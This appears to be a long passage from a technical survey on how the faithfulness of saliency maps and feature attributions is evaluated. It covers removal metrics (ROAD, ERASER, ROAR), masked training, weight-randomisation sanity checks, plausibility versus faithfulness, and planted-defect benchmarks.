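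Recent work still uses ROAD, sometimes in ways that avoid part of the problem. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) applies it to mammograms, replacing between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels. It measures how much more the classifier's score drops when the most salient pixels are replaced first than when the least salient are. An uninformative map should score zero. This helps with random smooth maps, because both orders remove solid patches, whose effects cancel out on average. Sharp and smooth maps still aren't comparable, because following a smooth map that is even slightly right removes the evidence it highlights more completely than following a sharp one.

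Neighbour-based replacement is also easier to interpret on these scans than on most photographs. The median lesion covers only 1.3% of the breast pixels, and filling it in from the surrounding tissue gives a rough picture of the same breast without the lesion, which is close to what a doctor would want to compare the scan with.

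## Removing words and training models to expect gaps

Researchers can get a fair estimate of a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, but they can't average the neighbouring words to estimate a missing word. When they test saliency maps on text, they usually either delete the marked words and close up the sentence, or replace each one with a placeholder called a mask token, which keeps the length the same. Both methods give the model text unlike the text it was trained on.

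### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual scores for text come from a benchmark of seven datasets that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled to compare explanations of language models:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(marked words alone)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the marked words should lower p. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because the marked words alone should keep p about the same.

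Suppose a model gives the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Marked word | p without it | p with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| drags | 0.97 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.80 |

A map that marks "superb" does well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its sufficiency is below zero because the model becomes more confident once "drags" is removed. A map that marks "drags" has negative comprehensiveness, a sign that the word counted against the prediction.

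The two scores resemble deletion and insertion for images, and they can conflict in the same way when a text contains the same evidence twice.

Many attribution methods score every word instead of marking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed, or kept only, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results, with random scores as a baseline. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.187, compared with 0.142 for the plain gradient, 0.129 for the model's attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. But the test suits LIME, which calculates its scores in a similar way, by altering the text many times and measuring how the model's output changes.

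Attention weights did much worse on some tasks. When the model checked claims against source texts, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, and its sufficiency was the same as random.

### What a mask token means to a model

According to the distribution-shift objection, nobody can tell whether a model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was unlike its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing for a single trained model. They argue that replacing the words undoubtedly caused the change in that model's output, and that a model trained on masked text would be a different model.

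Hase and colleagues' own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar masked text depends partly on its random initial weights and on training choices such as the regularisation settings, whereas people expect a map to show which features the model has learned from its data to treat as evidence. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

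They give the example of BERT, a widely used language model, trained further to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, so a word's importance is the probability the model gives for that word minus the probability it gives for the mask token. The mask token never appears in the sentiment data, so the data can't teach the model how to classify it. With invented numbers, one training run might give "good" a probability of 0.95 and the mask token 0.50, which makes the importance of "good" 0.45. A run with a different random seed might give the mask token 0.90, and the importance would drop to 0.05, even though both models give "good" the same probability.

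Hase and colleagues' premise about what people expect is plausible, but they assume it, and they acknowledge that different groups may read explanations differently. Random seeds also affect how a model handles ordinary text, though less than text with words removed, because training data constrain the model's behaviour much more on text that resembles them.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how loosely a model's behaviour on altered text is constrained. It deliberately inflated ERASER's scores using a detector that recognises which kind of input the model has received. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same. The comprehensiveness of random word scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65, about four times LIME's uninflated score. A model's behaviour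 on complete texts is therefore a poor guide to the scores its explanations will get.

### Training on texts with missing words

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to show the model masked texts during training. Each text in a batch appears twice, once intact and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label. This training lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with random words removed by up to 22.9 points.

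Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from models with ordinary training. The best two were mask tokens and a method that leaves the words in the text but stops the model from attending to them. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse. They treat low accuracy as a sign that the altered text is unfamiliar to the model. This inference is doubtful for substitute words, which read like normal text but can change its meaning, for instance by turning "superb" into "awful". Training on masked texts almost eliminated the differences between the four methods that don't use substitutes.

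It also changed the explanation scores. The table shows the scores for two of the datasets, multiplied by 100. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Method | SNLI sufficiency, ordinary training | SNLI sufficiency, masked training | BoolQ comprehensiveness, ordinary training | BoolQ comprehensiveness, masked training |
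|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, improves several random sets step by step and did better still. Both methods directly optimise the score used to evaluate them, so their better results show that they are more faithful only if the score is a good measure of faithfulness.

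Most scores got worse after masked training. Hase and colleagues think this is because strange inputs make it easy to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The drop in scores fits their argument, but the models may also have learned to rely on whatever words remain, in which case each word actually matters less.

### Recursive ROAR

Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR to text and changed it to deal with redundancy. Their version, Recursive ROAR, runs as follows:

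1. Train a model and compute the importance of every word.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts, and use it to recompute the importance of the remaining words.
4. Mask the next 10%, leave the earlier gaps in place, and repeat until no words remain.

In a review that contains both "great" and "liked", the first round might mask "great". The new model then has to rely on "liked", so a good attribution method ranks that word at the top and the next round masks it. Ordinary ROAR keeps the original ranking, so it may not mask "liked" until late in the test. On a dataset of long, repetitive health records, the plain gradient beat random removal only in the recursive version.

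Masking 10% of the words at a time is a compromise that saves computation but can leave redundant words unmasked. On bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories with questions, masking about 30 words chosen by the plain gradient in one step left accuracy at 65%. Masking only 10 words, one at a time with retraining after each, lowered it to 30%.

Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets, using both an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT). They scored each measure by comparing its performance curve with the curve for random masking. A score of 100 means that the first round of masking lowers performance as much as masking everything, and a negative score means the measure did worse than random. The table shows two of the measures.

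| Dataset | LSTM, plain gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, plain gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes health records | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No measure was best for every task and model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients did worse than random for one model and was the best measure for the other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so a developer can't rely on someone else's benchmark to choose a method. They also doubt that Integrated Gradients is usually worth the extra computation, since it takes about 50 times as much as the plain gradient. Attention weights, which many earlier papers had called unfaithful, were among the best measures for the LSTM on most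 tasks.

The test itself may cause some of the low scores. Removing the words that support the correct label can leak that label, as removing the stroke from pictures of 1s did. Madsen and colleagues say that such leaks can make a measure look less faithful, but not more faithful. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly after 60% of the words were removed, as we would expect if the label had leaked.

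Recomputing the maps would also help with the wolf classifier, because a good method would highlight the ears once a retrained classifier relied on them. But the method would then be scored on a series of maps of different models, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a method for a model architecture, not for one trained model.

### Avoiding repeated retraining

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and two colleagues trained RoBERTa to accept any pattern of gaps. They left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. Ordinary performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Recomputing importance after each removal still takes some computation, but only on the test texts, and it requires no retraining.

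They checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the models. With every word masked, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models trained with masking generally matched that baseline. They also used a statistical test to compare the models' internal activity on texts masked according to each importance measure with their activity on randomly masked texts. After masked training, the test showed almost no sign of unfamiliar input. They note that such a test can detect a mismatch but can't prove that none exists.

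The faithfulness scores were much higher than under Recursive ROAR. On bAbI-2, a simpler set of stories, the plain gradient's score rose from 57.8 to 96.3 and that of Integrated Gradients from 42.0 to 98.3. These comparisons are imperfect because the models differ. The paper suggests that part of the gain comes from the absence of label leaks, and that gradients may also work better on models that are robust to missing words.

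Measures that work by masking words did best, as expected, because the model now supports masking. One of them searches for the masking order that does the most damage, so it optimises the same quantity that the test reports. It scored 187 on a set of film-review sentences. Scores above 100 are possible because removing only the words that support the correct answer can push the model toward the opposite answer.

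Zheng and colleagues save computation with F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes one copy of an existing model and uses it to evaluate every attribution method. During fine-tuning, the gaps cover up to 10% of the input by default. The test removes a random half of the marked features, but never more than 10% of the whole input. If a map marks 60 words in a 200-word text, half would be 30, but the limit is 20. The test repeats the random choice 50 times and averages the results.

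When Zheng and colleagues checked the tests with noisy maps, plain removal and ROAR ranked Grad-CAM maps of small photographs in nearly the reverse of the correct order. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order), plain removal scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60. On text, plain removal and F-Fidelity were both nearly perfect, so Zheng and colleagues recommend plain removal for models that cope well with missing words.

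This is weaker evidence for plain removal than it looks. It is fairly easy to tell an intact map from one that is 20% or 100% noise, but two reasonable attribution methods may differ much less. A test can also rank maps correctly even if the model's arbitrary response to mask tokens distorts the size of the scores.

| Test | Extra training | Model that produces the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER's metrics | None | The original model |
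| Recursive ROAR | A new model for each method and amount of masking | A series of retrained models |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy for all methods | The copy |
| Masked fine-tuning | One longer training run | The model people will use, if its developers planned for this |

### Whether it is still the same model

Developers who haven't released a model yet can train it on masked texts, test its maps and release that same model, so that the tested maps describe the model people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* recommends this approach but acknowledges that developers have to plan for the testing in advance.

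Auditing an existing model is harder because training with gaps may change which features the model uses even if its accuracy stays the same, as retraining without the snow would for the wolf classifier. The new model may be better, but it is a poor guide to whether the original relies on snow. The lower scores that Hase and colleagues found after masked training might reflect such a change. F-Fidelity's fine-tuning is lighter, so its copy may stay closer to the original, but similar accuracy wouldn't prove that the two models use the same features.

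*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changing the input or the model's internal concepts, and if training prepared the model for those changes. For masking, the model must have been trained on masked texts. Requiring such training is sensible for a removal test, but it seems wrong as part of the definition of faithfulness. A map that shows the wolf classifier's reliance on snow is correct even if the classifier was never trained on images with gaps. The lack of such training only makes the map harder to check.

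### Removal tests on large language models

Choosing what to remove is more complicated with large language models, because their input usually includes instructions as well as the text in question. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) applied ERASER's metrics to five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether removing attention layers, which reduces the computation a model needs, also affects the faithfulness of its explanations. They removed up to 16 layers, one at a time, and tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on 200 texts from each of eight datasets. For each text, they removed or kept the top 10% to 50% of tokens (words and word fragments).

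Accuracy often changed little. Removing 8 of Llama-2's 32 attention layers lowered its accuracy from 77.7% to 76.5% on BoolQ and from 76.3% to 74.2% on a set of easy science questions. But the faithfulness scores often got worse, and could change sharply even when accuracy was stable. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a smaller model's explanations remain faithful.

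Their results support caution, but the scores could also have changed for other reasons. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's original confidence, so a model that starts at 0.6 has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.9. Tropeano and colleagues found that removing layers also changed how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Score differences between models therefore reflect both the models' confidence and the quality of the maps. Tropeano and colleagues also scored the instruction tokens, so removing tokens could make the task unclear. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem in datasets that paired a question with a document by never removing the question.

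A good score may depend on very few words. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the top-ranked tokens with blank space and found that, on a hate-speech dataset, removing the few explicit terms picked out by Integrated Gradients caused large drops in accuracy. The paper criticises the method for missing words that matter in context. But part of its evidence is low overlap with a reference set of words, which can't show that the model used the missing ones. A map that marks only a few slurs is faithful if those slurs decide the model's answer.

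A model that writes text instead of choosing a label can use what it learned in training to write something plausible when information is missing from the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed whole sentences from the prompt, had the model write again and used another model to check whether the new text still supported the original statement. Removal had a limited effect with every attribution method for this reason. If a prompt gives a famous person's birthplace, for example, a model may still state it correctly after that sentence is removed, even though the sentence could have influenced the original answer. This is the redundancy problem again, but one copy of the information is inside the model, so removing words from the prompt doesn't remove it.

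The names of the scores also no longer reliably show whether higher or lower is better. In that paper, high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better, the reverse of ERASER. *DePass* (2025), which tests an attribution method on Llama and Qwen models, reports sufficiency as the confidence that remains when only the top tokens are kept, so higher is better there too.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gaps altogether. They compare the probability of the model's response to the actual prompt with its average probability over all the tokens that could stand in one position. The average gives more weight to tokens that the model itself considers likely there:

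importance of a token = log [p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

In an invented example, a prompt asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9. If the probability of "Paris" averages 0.09 across the possible words in that position, including "France" itself, the ratio is 10 and the importance of "France" is about 2.3. The method needs no mask token or retraining, and the model's own probabilities determine which substitutes count. But the full average has one term for every token in the vocabulary, or 128,256 terms per prompt position for Llama-3. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models on only seven prompts, too few to show how well the method works in general.

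## Maps that look right but ignore the model

Removal tests change the input and measure the effect on the output. Researchers can also keep the input fixed, change the model and check whether the map changes. If a map looks the same for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, it presumably doesn't show what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presented two tests based on this idea, and several popular methods did badly on them.

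### Replacing what the network has learned

For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers. They started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked back towards the input in 17 stages, until nothing the network had learned was left. After each stage they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

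For the second test, they trained a network on digit images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels well enough to get more than 95% of the training images right, but it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map is the same for both networks, it can't explain how the images relate to the labels.

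| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object's shape remains | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |

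Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also stayed almost the same when the weights were random.

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input comes from multiplying by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels of a digit image have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is the background. The trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and the random network's are −0.6, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.5. Gradient × input gives 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.7 and 0.5 for the random one. If the maps show only absolute values, both show the pen stroke on a blank background, even though the gradients differ at every pixel.

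Similarly, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map of its photograph after several stages of randomisation. But when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the map's values into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. On one standard measure of how alike two images look, Grad-CAM's maps of the photographs stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents an image network with built-in maps, gives a more extreme example. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 is the maximum, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10%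 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values, because they score high almost regardless of which patches have the highest values.

### The likeness to an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop and its variants produced the saliency maps that most resembled an edge detector's output. These maps also hardly changed when the researchers randomized the model's weights.

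"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a very simple network to explain how edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. The network slides one random 3-by-3 filter over the image, turns negative results into zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an evenly coloured area, the units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the values differ and the edge shows up in the map.

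People also expect to find the evidence at edges. The outline of a bird includes its beak, eye and wings, so a person who sees them highlighted may assume the model used them to answer "junco". Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

A map can also look like an edge detector's and still depend on the model. Maps from SEAMS, the method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve the output, are an example. Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all of a network's weights and repeated the search on 100 photographs. The areas selected before and after had an average overlap of 0.042, where 1 would mean identical areas. The original maps' appearance was therefore a bad guide to whether they depended on the network's training, though this doesn't prove that the maps were right.

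### When a correct map should stay the same

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the tasks confounded the 2018 results. A digit image contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case a correct map would highlight it for both. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the middle. If the map doesn't change between the two networks, the reason may be the task rather than the method.

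They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to identify the incomplete images. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and the label always came from the group of classes that included espresso.

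Guided Backprop passed the checks on these tasks. Its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but covered both photographs for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method. They suspect that the checks, when done properly, are so easy that they don't distinguish between the methods.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model altogether. The method may still be unreliable for ordinary photographs, because a map of a single bird may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also presented only example maps, and they tested random weights but not shuffled labels. They judged the examples by eye, but they had designed the tasks so that they knew what a correct map should highlight.

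Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add two objections. One is that noise gets an excellent score on the test. A map of random values has no correlation with any other map, so it seems to change completely when the weights do. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result.

Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either. A correct map should then give the lake a low score before and after randomisation, so the map should change only partly. The same problem affects *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which randomised only the last three layers of a network and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with similarities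 of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. SplitLRP may be insensitive to what the network has learned, or its maps may mostly reflect the unchanged layers.

This objection can't fully explain Guided Backprop's failure, because its maps hardly changed even after all 17 stages, when no trained layers remained. Binder and colleagues also point out that Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient methods in a removal test with blurred patches. But that test has the usual weaknesses of removal metrics, and several of the researchers had helped develop LRP. Their points about noise and the lower layers are stronger because they don't depend on that test.

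### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the test to deal with these objections. Their first version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them. The gradient methods did worse on this version, as one would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

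The second version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how varied the values in each map are, using entropy, and calculates the relative increase:

score = (entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

For example, if the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A higher score is better. The reasoning is that a random network is less certain of its answers, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

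On this version, Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so every method passed the basic test of depending on the model. But in some settings, maps made of random values narrowly beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the original test and both revisions, which scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The revisions usually scored higher than the original, though often only slightly.

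The entropy version of the test also relies on a doubtful assumption, since an uncertain network could still respond to a simple part of the image. An unfaithful method could do well on this version too. For example, a method could outline the main object when the network is confident and draw random static when it isn't. The entropy of its maps would rise sharply after randomisation, even though the outline would never show which features the network used.

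Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. They are right that passing isn't enough, but a saliency method only needs to pass if the correct maps for the two networks would differ. A failure counts most against a method on a task like the espresso and the baboon, where the correct maps clearly should differ.

### Why people's approval can't measure faithfulness

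Even a map that depends on the model may describe it wrongly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't detect this by looking at the map, because they don't know what the model used and can only compare the map with their own idea of how to do the task.

The argument also applies to evidence that people mark in advance, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour or the words a reader underlines in a film review. These marks show what a person would use to reach the correct answer. They are an especially poor standard when the model is wrong, because the map then has to show what led the model to its incorrect answer.

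Two classifiers might both recognise wolves correctly, one by the snow and the other by the ears and muzzle. A researcher might draw a box around the wolf in each photograph and score each saliency map by the share of its highlights inside the box.

| | Faithful map | Map that always marks the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the snow | Low score | High score |
| Classifier that uses the ears and muzzle | High score | High score |

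The method that always marks the animal gets the better average score, although its maps can't be used to tell the classifiers apart. The faithful method loses points only on the faulty classifier, where a developer most needs it.

A low score may therefore occur because the map is wrong or because the model depends on the wrong signals, as Covert and Lee (2022) point out in their lecture slides, *Evaluating XAI*. The model may also depend on a legitimate signal that the people who marked the images didn't know about.

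An explanation that looks right but ignores the model can have serious consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the model relied on the defendant's postcode but the explanation highlighted earlier convictions, the judge would have no reason to object. A less convincing explanation might have done less harm.

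Agreement with people, or plausibility, is still a popular standard for judging explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that proposed explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative evaluation, 62 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's 12 criteria.

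They want researchers to stop using plausibility to choose or improve methods. In their example, an AI system is right 90% of the time, and more plausible maps lead doctors to accept its answer in an extra 5% of all cases. If the maps are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, a tenth of these extra cases are errors, so the doctors accept wrong answers in another 0.5% of all cases.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the other 4.5%, in which the doctors accept a correct answer. Whether patients are better off depends on how often the doctors would have been right by themselves. The example does show that a plausible map can make people more willing to accept the system's answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

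### What human judgement is good for

Plausibility still matters, because a faithful map won't help people who can't make sense of it. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that a map must first be faithful, and that doctors can then use its plausibility to judge whether the model's decision is sound. If they know the map is faithful and it highlights the edge of the scan instead of the lesion, they have a good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

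Comparing maps with human marks also makes it possible to search thousands of images for this kind of problem. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, use three measures:

- the share of the human-marked area that the map also highlights
- the share of the map's highlights that fall inside the human-marked area
- the area that both mark, divided by the area that at least one of them marks

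If a person marks four patches, a map highlights five, and three patches are in both sets, then the map has highlighted 3/4 of the person's patches, and the person has marked 3/5 of the map's. The shared patches are 3/6 of all the patches in either set. When the first measure is low and the second is high, the model seems to rely on only part of the object, such as a dog's face. When all three are zero, it seems to rely on the background.

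Sorting ImageNet photographs by these measures turned up a picture of an electric locomotive that the model had classified correctly with the help of the train tracks. In other cases the model was wrong, for instance when it used snow as evidence for an arctic fox. Maps that always mark the main object could not have revealed such cases.

Boggust and colleagues treat whether the maps are faithful to the model as a separate question, but their conclusions depend on it. They made the maps of these photographs with LIME. If LIME was wrong about the snow, the fault they found is in LIME, not the model. A developer could check by covering the snow and seeing whether the model still predicts "arctic fox", though the covering might itself affect the prediction.

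Developers can also use human marks to improve a model by training it to use the features that people consider relevant. A faithful map of the new model will then look more plausible. Jin and colleagues accept this as long as the maps change mainly because of what the model learns. Adjusting the attribution method until its maps look sensible would only hide the old model's faults. This distinction seems right, although people's marks may leave out useful evidence that the model has found.

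### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

Researchers still ask people to rate maps. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw plain gradient maps of 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and half from CIFAR-10. Each image came with maps from three networks, and the students didn't know which network had produced each map.

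The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network. The third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs some of the network's internal signals. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that, based on the explanation, they trusted the classification.

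| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Removal score (ROAD), clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Removal score (ROAD), CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students preferred the maps from the adversarially trained networks. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the third network's map as the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the first network's. A developer choosing between two equally faithful displays could reasonably use these findings about how the maps look to people with some expertise.

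The ratings rose by more than a point while the removal scores, where higher is better, hardly changed, so the ratings are not evidence of faithfulness. The students' comments suggest that they were comparing the maps with the objects in the pictures. They complained that the first network's maps highlighted "irrelevant pixels" and praised the third network's for matching the object better, but they had no way of knowing which pixels were irrelevant to the network.

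The study also used the same attribution method throughout, so it compared networks rather than methods. All three maps were gradients, so each correctly showed how its network would respond to tiny changes in the pixels. The speckled map may have accurately shown that its network was sensitive to scattered pixels.

The trust ratings are even harder to interpret. The students gave the lowest ratings to the network that was most accurate on ordinary images, where it beat the others by about 10 percentage points. Its accuracy on images altered to mislead it was below 10%, by far the worst, so in that sense it did deserve less trust. But the students rated their trust in each classification they saw, and the study didn't test whether they gave higher ratings to the correct ones.

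The sufficiency ratings have a similar limit, because people can feel that they understand a decision when they don't. To test whether the students understood the networks better, Bhusal and colleagues would have needed a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting each network's output for a new image.

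## Planted defects and whether maps reveal them

Experimenters can build a flaw into a model, such as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, so that they know what a faithful map should highlight. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, an early benchmark of this kind, Yang (2019) trained networks so that the relative importance of certain features was known in advance. Some attribution methods were especially prone to false positives, giving high scores to features that mattered little.

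### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned to rely on the background, they showed it skies and bamboo forests without any animals. It labeled 97% of these images as the animal paired with that background in training.

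Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two answer keys. The simple key assigns all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The weighted key does the same, but adjusts the background using the method's own map of that background without the animal. They measured agreement with structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the weighted key, so they concluded that the maps can reveal this kind of flaw.

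The weighted key inflates scores because it depends partly on the output of the method being scored. VarGrad had the highest score on the weighted key (0.98) but scored only 0.075 on the simple key. SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.89 on the weighted key and 0.063 on the simple one. The other 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the simple key. Those scores are reasonable evidence that most of the maps put a lot of importance on the background, but they are well short of a perfect match.

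The maps were less informative about other flaws. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training photographs, the map for a mislabelled photograph looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label. But even a faithful map might not differ, since a network might use the same parts of a dog to give either label.

They also made maps of clothing pictures using two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on digits. The two plain gradient maps looked fairly alike, with a structural similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only about 0.001.

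### Whether the network uses what was planted

The test on empty backgrounds showed that the network could answer from the background alone, but not that it ignored the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. For such a network, it is wrong to score maps as if the animals had no influence, because this would unfairly penalize a map that highlights the bird.

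A network can reach perfect accuracy without using all the relevant objects in an image. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a dataset with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge of each image. Their network learned to classify the training images with 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the planted feature the only useful clue to the label. They keep each image's original label with probability r and otherwise flip it to the other class, so a network that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the label no longer depends on the bird. They then alter the images in one of the new classes, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring an area, so a network that scores well above 50% must be using the alteration.

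They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. The maps of these networks should have put nearly all the importance inside the altered area, but none of the five attribution methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of the importance inside the altered area. That area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put 40% there.

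Zhou and colleagues applied the same standard to images without the alteration, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class. A map that highlights an empty corner where the watermark would have been may therefore be correct.

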